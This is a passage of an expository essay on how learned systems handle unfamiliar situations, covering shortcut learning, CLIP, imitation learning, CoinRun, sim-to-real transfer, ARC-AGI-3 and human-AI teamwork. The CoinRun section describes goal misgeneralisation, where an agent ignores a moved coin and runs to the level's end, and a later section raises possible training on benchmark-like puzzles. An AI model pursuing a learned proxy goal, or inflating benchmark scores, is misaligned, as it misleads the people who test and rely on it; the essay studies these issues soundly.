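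In a hypothetical example, engineers have 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, one per patient. At hospital A 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B 10% do. Only A uses a token. A network that predicts pneumonia only when it detects the token correctly classifies 800 patients at A and 900 at B, or 85% overall. If the engineers hold back some of these X-rays for testing, the network will score about 85% on those too. Hospital C has no token, and 300 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The network classifies all 1,000 as free of pneumonia, so it is right 70% of the time but misses every patient who has it.

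If the lungs are no easier to read, training on the data from A and B does not push the network toward using them instead. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a simpler experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by position, and when the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. A rule based on position fits the training pictures as well as the rule based on shape that a person would assume was intended.

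Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger training sets will get rid of shortcuts. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a set with a hundred times as many photographs of cows will still show most of them on grass. But it will also contain more cows on beaches, and a network that relied only on grass would get these wrong during training. More data therefore helps only if it includes enough exceptions. The network's design can also help. A common type of network that applies the same filters across the whole picture could not have learned the rule about corners.

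Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint. Rats can still cope outside a laboratory, so a single shortcut doesn't prove that a learning system can't work outside its training conditions.

### Fifty networks with the same score

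The other cause is that a test may fail to distinguish good networks from bad ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same network fifty times on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. All fifty scored close to 75.9% on the standard test (standard deviation 0.1 points). On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7% (standard deviation 2.4 points). A network's standard score did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

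D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the test do not determine which of many rules the training will produce. They also found it in medicine, where ten copies of a program for detecting diabetic eye disease performed much alike on photographs from familiar types of camera but varied more on photographs from a type missing from the training data. If a company tests a household robot's vision system and then retrains it before delivery, the test results may not apply to the delivered robot.

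How much the choice of random numbers matters depends on how the test pictures differ from the training pictures. On ObjectNet, the fifty networks averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so the choice explains almost none of the drop. Two of the networks still gave different answers for about half the pictures.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger network first trained on about 300 million pictures. It averaged 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice the smaller network's average. The broader training raised the average, but copies of the larger network still differed more on altered pictures than on the standard test.

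### What theory can guarantee

Engineers would like to know before a robot is delivered how badly it could do in a new place. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out when a program trained in one setting should do well in another. For rules that sort things into two classes, such as "plate" and "not a plate", they proved that

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½*d* + λ.

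Here ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the rates at which the rule *h* is wrong in the old and new settings. The term λ is the smallest sum of these two error rates that any single rule of the same type could achieve. The divergence *d* measures how far apart the settings are. Two rules of that type may disagree with each other more often in one setting than in the other, and *d* is twice the largest such difference that any pair can produce.

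Suppose the rule is wrong 5% of the time in the old setting, *d* is 0.40, and λ is 0.02. Then the error in the new setting is at most 0.05 + 0.40/2 + 0.02 = 0.27, or 27%.

Suppose the best joint rule is wrong 1% of the time in each setting. Whenever the trained rule and the best rule disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 6% of cases in the old setting. In the new setting, they can disagree on at most 20 percentage points more, or 26%. The best rule is wrong there 1% of the time, so the trained rule is wrong at most 27% of the time.

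The 27% is a ceiling, and the true error could be 2%, so a large divergence doesn't prove that a system will fail. Estimating *d* requires pictures from the new setting, and estimating λ also requires labels for them, so a manufacturer can't calculate the ceiling for a home that nobody has visited. Modern networks can represent so many rules that ½*d* may come close to 1, and a ceiling near 100% is useless. The formula also gives the same ceiling to all networks of one type that have the same error in the old setting, so it can't be used to choose the best of D'Amour and colleagues' fifty networks.

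### Better on the old pictures, better on the new

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed that the straight line Recht and colleagues had found was common. They compared many networks' accuracy in old and new settings, using images of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife camera images, among others. In most cases, accuracy in the new setting rose closely with accuracy in the old one, regardless of network design, amount of training data or length of training. The link was weaker for some artificial distortions and for the tumour images in WILDS.

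This is consistent with the result for the fifty networks, whose standard scores predicted nothing because they were almost identical. Miller and colleagues compared good networks with bad ones, so the standard scores differed much more.

This result is a problem for the fourth step of the dead-end argument, which holds that progress on restricted systems doesn't add up. In image recognition, years of work on one fixed set of photographs also improved results on photographs that nobody had been working on. A defender of the argument can answer that accuracy on the new photographs is still well below accuracy on the old ones. On ObjectNet, networks improved between 2012 and 2018, but the gap did not close. If progress could only follow this pattern, networks might have to become nearly perfect on familiar pictures to be merely decent on unfamiliar ones.

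### CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was well above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet instead of ImageNet's labels. It trained two networks together, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text, so that each picture's list was close to its own caption's and far from the other captions'. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a plate" for each possible answer, and CLIP picks the phrase whose list is closest to the picture's.

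OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way that happened to have the same score there.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet's objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP scored 4 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while ResNet-101 scored 44 points lower. When OpenAI's researchers then fitted CLIP's output to ImageNet's labels, its ImageNet score rose by 9 points, but its average score on the unfamiliar sets fell slightly. Some of the improvement a network gets from training on one collection evidently doesn't carry over to others.

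CLIP correctly read only 88% of the handwritten digits in a standard test, worse than a very simple program trained on that test's own examples. Its developers searched the 400 million pictures it had learned from and found almost nothing that looked like those digits. They thought CLIP had mostly avoided the problem of unfamiliar pictures by learning from data so varied that few pictures were unfamiliar to it.

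### Generalisation or coverage?

In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues changed one feature of CLIP's training at a time, including the captions, the amount of data and the training objective. The variety of the training pictures explained most of CLIP's robustness, and the other features contributed little. This rules out the idea that captions give a network some special understanding, but it doesn't show how variety helps. Varied pictures could include a close match for nearly every test picture, or they could force the network to learn rules that also hold for pictures without a match.

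In 2023, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's accuracy came from training on pictures that closely matched the test pictures. From a large public collection of captioned pictures, they removed those that resembled the test pictures more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, then trained CLIP on the rest. It lost some accuracy on some tests but remained far more accurate than a network trained on ImageNet, so close matches could not fully explain its performance.

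A year later the same group removed whole styles of picture from the training data, so that one version of CLIP was trained on photographs but no drawings or paintings. It lost much of its advantage on drawings. The two results are compatible, because CLIP could do without near-copies of a test picture but still depended heavily on training with other pictures of the same general kind.

CLIP's results give both sides some support. If its success comes mainly from coverage, the third premise survives, because adding cases improved performance on those kinds of case and much less on others. But the second premise, that nobody can prepare for the ways in which human surroundings vary, looks weaker, since 400 million pictures prepared CLIP for odd positions in thousands of homes without anybody listing them. If the success comes partly from generalisation, the third premise is in doubt too. For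 a household robot the difference may be small in practice, because a robot with good data about nearly every sort of kitchen would be useful even if nothing it learned applied elsewhere.

Coverage is harder to get for robots than for pictures, however. People had already put billions of captioned photographs online for their own reasons, but there was no comparable online collection of touch-sensor readings from a robot's gripper as a wet glass begins to slip.

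### Current models

Results from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks (2018) argued that computer vision was far from solved. He cited a vision system for cars that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign because of a few strips of black and white tape. Somebody had placed the tape to deceive the system, so the case showed more about how the system differed from human sight than about how often it would fail on an ordinary road.

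The large gaps on the older tests have closed. Meta's Perception Encoder, a successor to CLIP released in April 2025, scored 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on the rebuilt version and 88.2% on ObjectNet, again without training on ImageNet's labels. ObjectNet has fewer kinds of object to confuse, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the other two, but the 40-point drop has clearly disappeared. The larger architectural changes that Barbu and colleagues proposed were unnecessary for this test, since most of the improvement came from more varied data and larger networks of familiar types.

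ObjectNet's pictures may no longer be new to the models tested on them, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and models now learn from much of the internet. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that others could search training data for copies. The border helps only if a company searches its data or lets outsiders do so.

In 2025 An Vo and colleagues tested for shortcuts directly by altering familiar pictures, such as giving an animal an extra leg or adding a fourth stripe to a three-stripe sportswear logo. They asked leading vision-language models to count the legs or stripes. The models got the unaltered pictures right, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was about 17%, typically because they gave the usual number. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the figure doesn't measure how models perform in late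 2026, but it does show that a model can recognise nearly everything in ObjectNet and still report what is normally there instead of what is in the picture. That error would matter if a robot were counting the tablets in a pill organiser.

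## Learned behaviour in unfamiliar situations, 2010 to 2026

A robot's actions affect what its camera shows next. If it sets a cup too close to the edge of a table, the next image may show the cup tipping over. A robot that learned from careful people may never have seen this.

Small error rates matter more for acting than for classifying. Suppose a robot needs 100 steps to clear a table, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if it makes a single mistake. If its mistakes are independent, it will clear about 37% of tables (0.99¹⁰⁰). To clear 99% of them, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

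The calculation underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can try again. If the robot notices every failed step and gets one more attempt with the same 99% chance, only one step in 10,000 fails for good, and the robot clears 99% of the tables. But the second attempt can be harder than the first, because a cup lying in a puddle of coffee is harder to pick up than one standing upright. How much a mistake matters depends largely on whether the robot can still act well in the situation it created.

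### Copying an expert

One simple way to teach a robot a task is to record a person doing it many times, then train a policy to predict the person's next action from each camera image. Researchers call this *behaviour cloning*. It treats choosing an action as a form of classification, with images as inputs and actions as labels, so engineers can measure the policy's error rate on held-out demonstrations.

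That error rate only describes situations that the expert got into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound, which Ross and Bagnell had already published, on what can happen when the policy acts by itself. Call the error rate ε and the number of steps T, and let the most that any step can cost be 1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. The measured error rate says nothing about its behaviour there, so the proof assumes the worst, an extra cost of up to 1 for every step of the task, or T in all. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

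extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is at most 10%. A mistake can spoil at most 100 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most 10. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number would be 0.1. Making the task twice as long doubles the 0.1 but quadruples the upper bound of 10.

Some tasks come fairly close to this upper bound. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for a program that writes out a sequence, predicting each item from the one before. In the simplest case, with two possible items, one wrong item makes the next ones wrong too, until a second error cancels the first. For the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 wrong items, 47 times as many as there would be if errors did not spread.

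Mistakes do less harm if they are easy to correct. Suppose the expert could take over after any single wrong action and finish the task at an extra cost of at most *u*. Then a policy with error rate ε *in the situations its own actions lead to* has an extra cost of at most *u*Tε. In the example, *u* = 2 gives a limit of 0.2. However, behaviour cloning neither measures the error rate in those situations nor trains the policy to reduce it.

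### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to deal with this. The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings. Then the policy performs the task while the expert states the right action for each situation that comes up. The engineers add these corrections to the original recordings, train a new policy on all the data, and repeat the process. If a policy tends to drift towards the edge of a table, the next round of data will contain many examples of how to get away from the edge.

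One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and a kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering. Policies trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed nothing about how to recover from a mistake. DAgger used the same simple type of controller and about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

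In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The program trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had never been in that position. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free and travelled an average of about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage. DAgger made less difference in reading handwritten words, where the program's last guess affected only a small part of its next input. It raised accuracy on that task from 83.6% to 85.5%.

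The kart results partly support the dead-end argument and partly undermine it. Adding more cases of the kind already in the data did not help, as the argument's third premise predicts, but adding cases of a different kind solved the problem with no change to the controller. Nobody had to list the kart's possible mistakes beforehand, because they came up as it drove. In a kitchen, this method would take a lot of human work, because somebody would have to watch the robot nearly drop the glasses and tell it each time what it should have done.

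### What later theory changed

For over a decade, many researchers took the T² bound as a reason to expect plain imitation to fail at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic, at least under certain conditions. When a task becomes twice as long, keeping the total error constant can take four times as many demonstrations in the older analysis, but only twice as many in theirs.

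They obtained this by training with the *logarithmic loss*, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to something the expert did, and by analysing whole demonstrations instead of separate steps. The bound T²ε is still correct for a given error rate ε, but their result concerns how many demonstrations are needed to learn a good policy. They also proved that methods such as DAgger can't do better in general without further assumptions about the policies.

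The guarantee against quadratic growth in error assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner uses one policy throughout the task, and the policies it can represent include the expert's own. A linear controller looking at a tiny image of a racetrack probably couldn't represent a person's steering exactly, which may partly explain why DAgger helped the karts so much. If the expert's actions vary, as people's do, quadratic growth can return, although Foster and colleagues found a condition, similar to being able to recover from mistakes, under which it doesn't. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitators worse relative to the expert, once rewards were scaled to the length of the task. They still thought that the instability of plain imitation and the benefits of corrections were probably real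 in practice.

In 2025, however, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved a less encouraging result for systems whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. In these systems, the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and the system tends to settle down after a disturbance. Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out can prevent this, and so can more complicated policies, including some that commit to a short series of movements at a time. Theory therefore no longer supports a simple rule that imitation must fail at long tasks, but it doesn't give robot builders much reassurance either.

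### New levels of the same game

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns a task by practising it and receiving rewards for success, rather than by copying an expert. Because it learns from situations that its own actions lead to, it avoids the main problem of behaviour cloning. It may still depend on the places where it practised.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a video game OpenAI built to measure this dependence. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the coin is the only reward. A computer generates each level from a number, so researchers can train one program (an *agent*) on exactly 100 levels and another on 10,000, then test both on levels that neither has played.

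OpenAI trained the agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. OpenAI later released Procgen, a collection of 16 such games, and found that agents typically needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to cope with new ones. In some of the games, agents needed as many as 10,000 to perform as well on new levels as on their training levels.

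With enough training levels and time, though, the agents learned to play nearly any CoinRun level almost perfectly. This contradicts the simplest version of the third premise, that adding cases never prepares a system for cases missing from the list. But the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they differed only in ways the game's designers had provided for.

### The agent that ran past the coin

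In CoinRun's standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that tries to get the coin behaves the same way, and earns the same reward, as one that tries to reach the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers moved the coin to a random place after training. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

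In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It is closely related to the shortcuts that image classifiers learn. The researchers distinguished it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In a home, a robot that gets stuck may only be a nuisance. But if a robot learned to clear dirty dishes in homes where they were always beside the sink, it might efficiently pick up whatever was beside the sink.

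Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, a standard trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned the right goal. The same researchers built an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without rewards there, and report that it went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

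More varied training also helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level learned to collect it anywhere in a level, even near the start, where it had never seen one. This is a small but clear case of an agent handling something outside the range of its data.

The fix was easy because the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem. If they had varied the background colour instead, the agent could have kept running to the end. Training covers only the variations that somebody thought to add or that already occur in the data. Testing on more standard levels would not have revealed the wrong goal either, because the agent scored perfectly on all of them.

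### From simulation to a real hand

Training robots on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so many researchers train them in simulation. But a simulated robot never matches the real one exactly. The friction may be slightly wrong, the real motors may respond late, or the camera may sit at a different angle. A policy can come to rely on details that are true only in the simulator and then fail on the real robot.

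*Domain randomisation* deals with this by varying the simulated conditions. Engineers train the policy with many values for the friction of a plastic cube, rather than trying to find the exact one, and they also vary the cube's size and the lighting. A policy that works throughout these ranges should also work on the real cube, if the real cube falls within them.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand. The team trained the hand's policy entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, began with a single simulated setting. When the policy did well at the edge of the current range for a factor, such as the size of the cube, the program widened that range, which made the training harder.

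The policy also had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it was adapting to the particular cube during use. No fixed way of pushing suits both a slippery cube and a sticky one, so a policy trained on thousands of different cubes may learn to infer from its first few pushes which kind it is holding.

The real hand solved the cube in 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles, which took 26 face rotations to undo, and in 60% of attempts on scrambles that took 15. An attempt failed if the hand dropped the cube or ran out of time. These rates come from only ten trials. If all 26 rotations were equally hard and independent, a 20% success rate would mean the hand completed each one about 94% of the time, so compounding error could explain much of its trouble with the full task.

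The achievement was also narrower than "solving a Rubik's cube" suggests. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and in the trials with these success rates, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. The policy had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube. But it often kept going when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. None of these disturbances had appeared in its simulated training, so these tests are better evidence of flexibility than the success rates are.

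Walking robots have since used the method outdoors. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues in Zurich reported that a four-legged robot whose controller had learned in simulation completed an hour-long hike in the Alps on a path nobody had prepared for it, in about the time recommended for human hikers. But a robot can walk well over rough ground without knowing what the ground is for, while tidying a kitchen requires knowing what the things in it are for. The simulator's designers also still have to choose which factors to vary.

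### Games without instructions

The agents in CoinRun practised on thousands of levels of the same game researchers tested them on. The ARC Prize Foundation built a benchmark to test AI systems on games they have never played. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win.

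The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game in which the player first has to find a way through a maze, then deal with guards, then avoid moving patrols.

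Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level at their first encounter. Every game can therefore be solved by some people, but a typical person doesn't complete all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

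The benchmark measures how few actions a player needs, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that a player won 48% of the games. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, the system's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

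When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. It also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different *harness*, the software that shows a model each picture, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

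In the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and the harness discards the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

OpenAI had already shown how much the handling of memory can affect a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. The same model scored 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history was summarised instead. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning for Astra, which scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

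TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fairer comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in about two months. The Decoder reports that the foundation, responding to OpenAI's results with Sol, said it uses one standard set-up to compare companies' models fairly. But a home robot could keep its earlier reasoning, so the 99.9% is the better guide to what a complete system can do in these games.

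The Provider Adapter is also a general tool, unlike a harness with strategies written for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% in another. The harness was brittle because its strategies were designed in advance for a particular kind of game.

### What the games leave out

As it played, Astra kept notes in a compressed notation of its own on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One note gave the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. ARC Prize reports that, with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything. The 99.9% run cost roughly $340 per game.

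Shakey's engineers had to write out every action the robot could take and what each would change. Astra worked out similar lists itself, in games whose rules it had not been given. This result is the strongest evidence so far against the third premise of the dead-end argument, because the private games were deliberately made different from the public ones and were supposed to be new to both the developers and the model.

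Astra's success warrants caution because a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and keeping the test games private doesn't rule this out. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned that code. If Astra trained on similar puzzles, its success would be more like that of an agent trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels.

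It is also unclear whether Astra counts as an extension of earlier systems. According to the foundation, simply training language models on more data achieved little on its first benchmark, and scores rose once models could reason at length before answering. These reasoning models are still neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, but they go through an extra stage of training, so they don't count as an extension if an extension may change only the amount and variety of the data.

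OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is a fair description of its 99.9% score. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games settle all five of the things a designer can fix beforehand, although they hide the goal and the effects of actions from the player. The grid also stays still while the model thinks, whereas a glass in a kitchen can keep slipping while a robot decides what to do, and there is no undo key if it breaks.

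The result is still relevant to robots despite these limits. A household robot will encounter unfamiliar taps and cupboard catches, and experimenting with one and remembering what happened is much the same skill as learning what a key does in one of these games. The guards and patrols are less like anything in a home, because they follow rules that a player can learn once and rely on for the rest of the game. People may change their behaviour in response to the robot. For example, a toddler may start hiding her spoon if the robot keeps taking it.

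## People as part of the environment, 2010 to 2026

A toddler who hides her spoon from a robot changes the robot's surroundings in response to what the robot did. Cupboards don't react to the robot, so if engineers measure how often the doors stick before it arrives, the figure should still hold afterward. People's habits, however, can change within days.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot stops whenever somebody steps in front of it. In the recordings its engineers used for training, people did this in 5% of encounters, so a trip with 20 encounters would include about one stop. Once the staff learn that the robot always gives way, they cut in front of it 40% of the time, and the same trip includes about eight stops. How often the robot meets each situation depends partly on its own behavior, so recordings made before it arrived could not have included the staff's new habit.

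People also cause distribution shift even when they don't adapt to the machine. They misunderstand what it is for, change their minds halfway through a task, and follow conventions missing from its training data, such as who goes through a door first.

### Working with strangers

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a cyclist who falls in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run to help. Somebody has to call an ambulance and somebody has to check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. This is *ad hoc teamwork*, in which teammates share a goal but have had no chance to agree on how to work together. The researchers challenged their field to build a machine that could do this well with teammates it had never met.

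Stone and colleagues also proposed a test in which the experimenter draws a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, removes one member at random and puts the machine in the empty place. A rival machine is tested in the same place, and the better teammate is the one with the higher total score over many such draws. The result depends on which teammates are chosen for the pool. They also suggested that a machine could carry a "toolbox" of methods for different classes of teammate and work out which class it has met. This would be another list of predefined cases, and the machine would again struggle with a person who fits none of them.

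### Private conventions

The easiest way to train a machine for teamwork is *self-play*, in which it practises with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show what can go wrong. Two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score only if they choose the same one, and nine of the levers are worth 1 point while the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, the copies soon settle on one of the nine, say the fourth, and always score 1 point. A separately trained pair may settle on the seventh. When players from different pairs meet, they match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

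The cooperative card game Hanabi poses the same difficulty. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and work together to build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for up to 25 points. They can give hints from a limited supply, each identifying all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Good players use hints to convey extra meaning, such as that the partner should play their newest card.

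*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents trained by self-play scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but far less with separately trained agents. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) puts the scores of these mixed teams at 0 to 5. One agent used colour hints to mark a card to discard and another to mark a card to play. The drop looks especially steep because the original experiment gave zero points to any game that ended in three mistakes, however many cards the players had placed.

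Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training. A convention such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working, because one player's red may be the other's green. Other-play raised the average score of separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, the average was 22.07 with other-play and 17.65 without it.

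Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 with separately trained agents of the same design, so a high score with other machines did not guarantee one with people. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), although those players may have been more experienced than the club members.

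People use conventions, so an agent that ignores all conventions will miss part of what they mean. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), agents learned to play three-player Hanabi without conventions. They scored almost as well with separately trained partners (20.41) as with copies of themselves (20.52). With a program that imitated human players, they scored only 13.10, compared with 12.18 for agents trained with other-play.

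Other-play also requires the designer to know which features of the game are interchangeable. In Hanabi these are the colours. A family's arbitrary choices, such as which of two identical hooks is for the visitor's towel, are harder to list.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

AlphaZero learned chess by self-play and still beat opponents it had never met. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this doesn't carry over to teamwork. An opponent's mistakes help a player who prepared for the best reply, but a player who counted on a partner to respond well does worse when the partner makes a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a competitive player chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and gets 7 because the opponent replies badly. A cooperative player chooses a move that will earn 8 points if the partner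 responds well, but they get 1 because the partner responds badly.

"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" (2019) reports experiments with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. In one kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents kept going round in one direction and bumping into the person until the person gave way.

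Carroll and colleagues then recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and used behaviour cloning to train a program to imitate them. They trained a new agent with this program as its partner instead of a copy of itself. Sixty people recruited online each played with one kind of agent. The new agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

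This is a large benefit from a crude model. The imitation sometimes got stuck walking into the other cook, so the researchers had to add a rule that made it move at random. Carroll and colleagues doubted that practice with just any erratic partner would have helped as much, because agents trained with a population of artificial partners had the same trouble as the self-play agents, but they didn't rule it out.

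The benefit was smaller with real people than with a simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. Players noticed, for example, that an agent always carried its soup along the same route, and they kept out of its way. Human adaptation is therefore not always a problem for a machine, and it can hide how little the machine contributes to the teamwork.

A person's wishes may also differ from what the game rewards. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player uses only tomatoes, as somebody who dislikes onions might. An agent that had practised with many partners, all pursuing a high score in different ways, added onions anyway and produced worthless mixed soups.

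More deliberate variety among training partners can help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained with partners that followed different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its average score with 25 people was higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. The difference was barely statistically significant and comes from one small kitchen, but it shows that a machine can be a good partner to strangers when the rest of the task is closed.

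### Pepper in the library

Conversation is harder than a game to restrict to predefined conditions. Designers of social robots long tried to do so with a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of the stages in a dialogue and the rules for moving between them. At each stage, the robot listens for certain words, and each word leads to one next stage.

For *Unraveling the thread* (2024), Tisserand, Stephenson and colleagues put a Pepper, a robot of this type, near the reception desk of a French university library. They recorded 730 interactions with passersby in about nine hours, averaging about 44 seconds each.

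In one of them, Pepper offered directions or information and asked whether the visitor was interested. The visitor said yes and asked for a coffee. The program recognised the "yes", moved to its next stage and talked over the request to ask how it could help, so the visitor had to ask again. The diagram allowed one action per turn, but the visitor had both accepted the offer and made a request.

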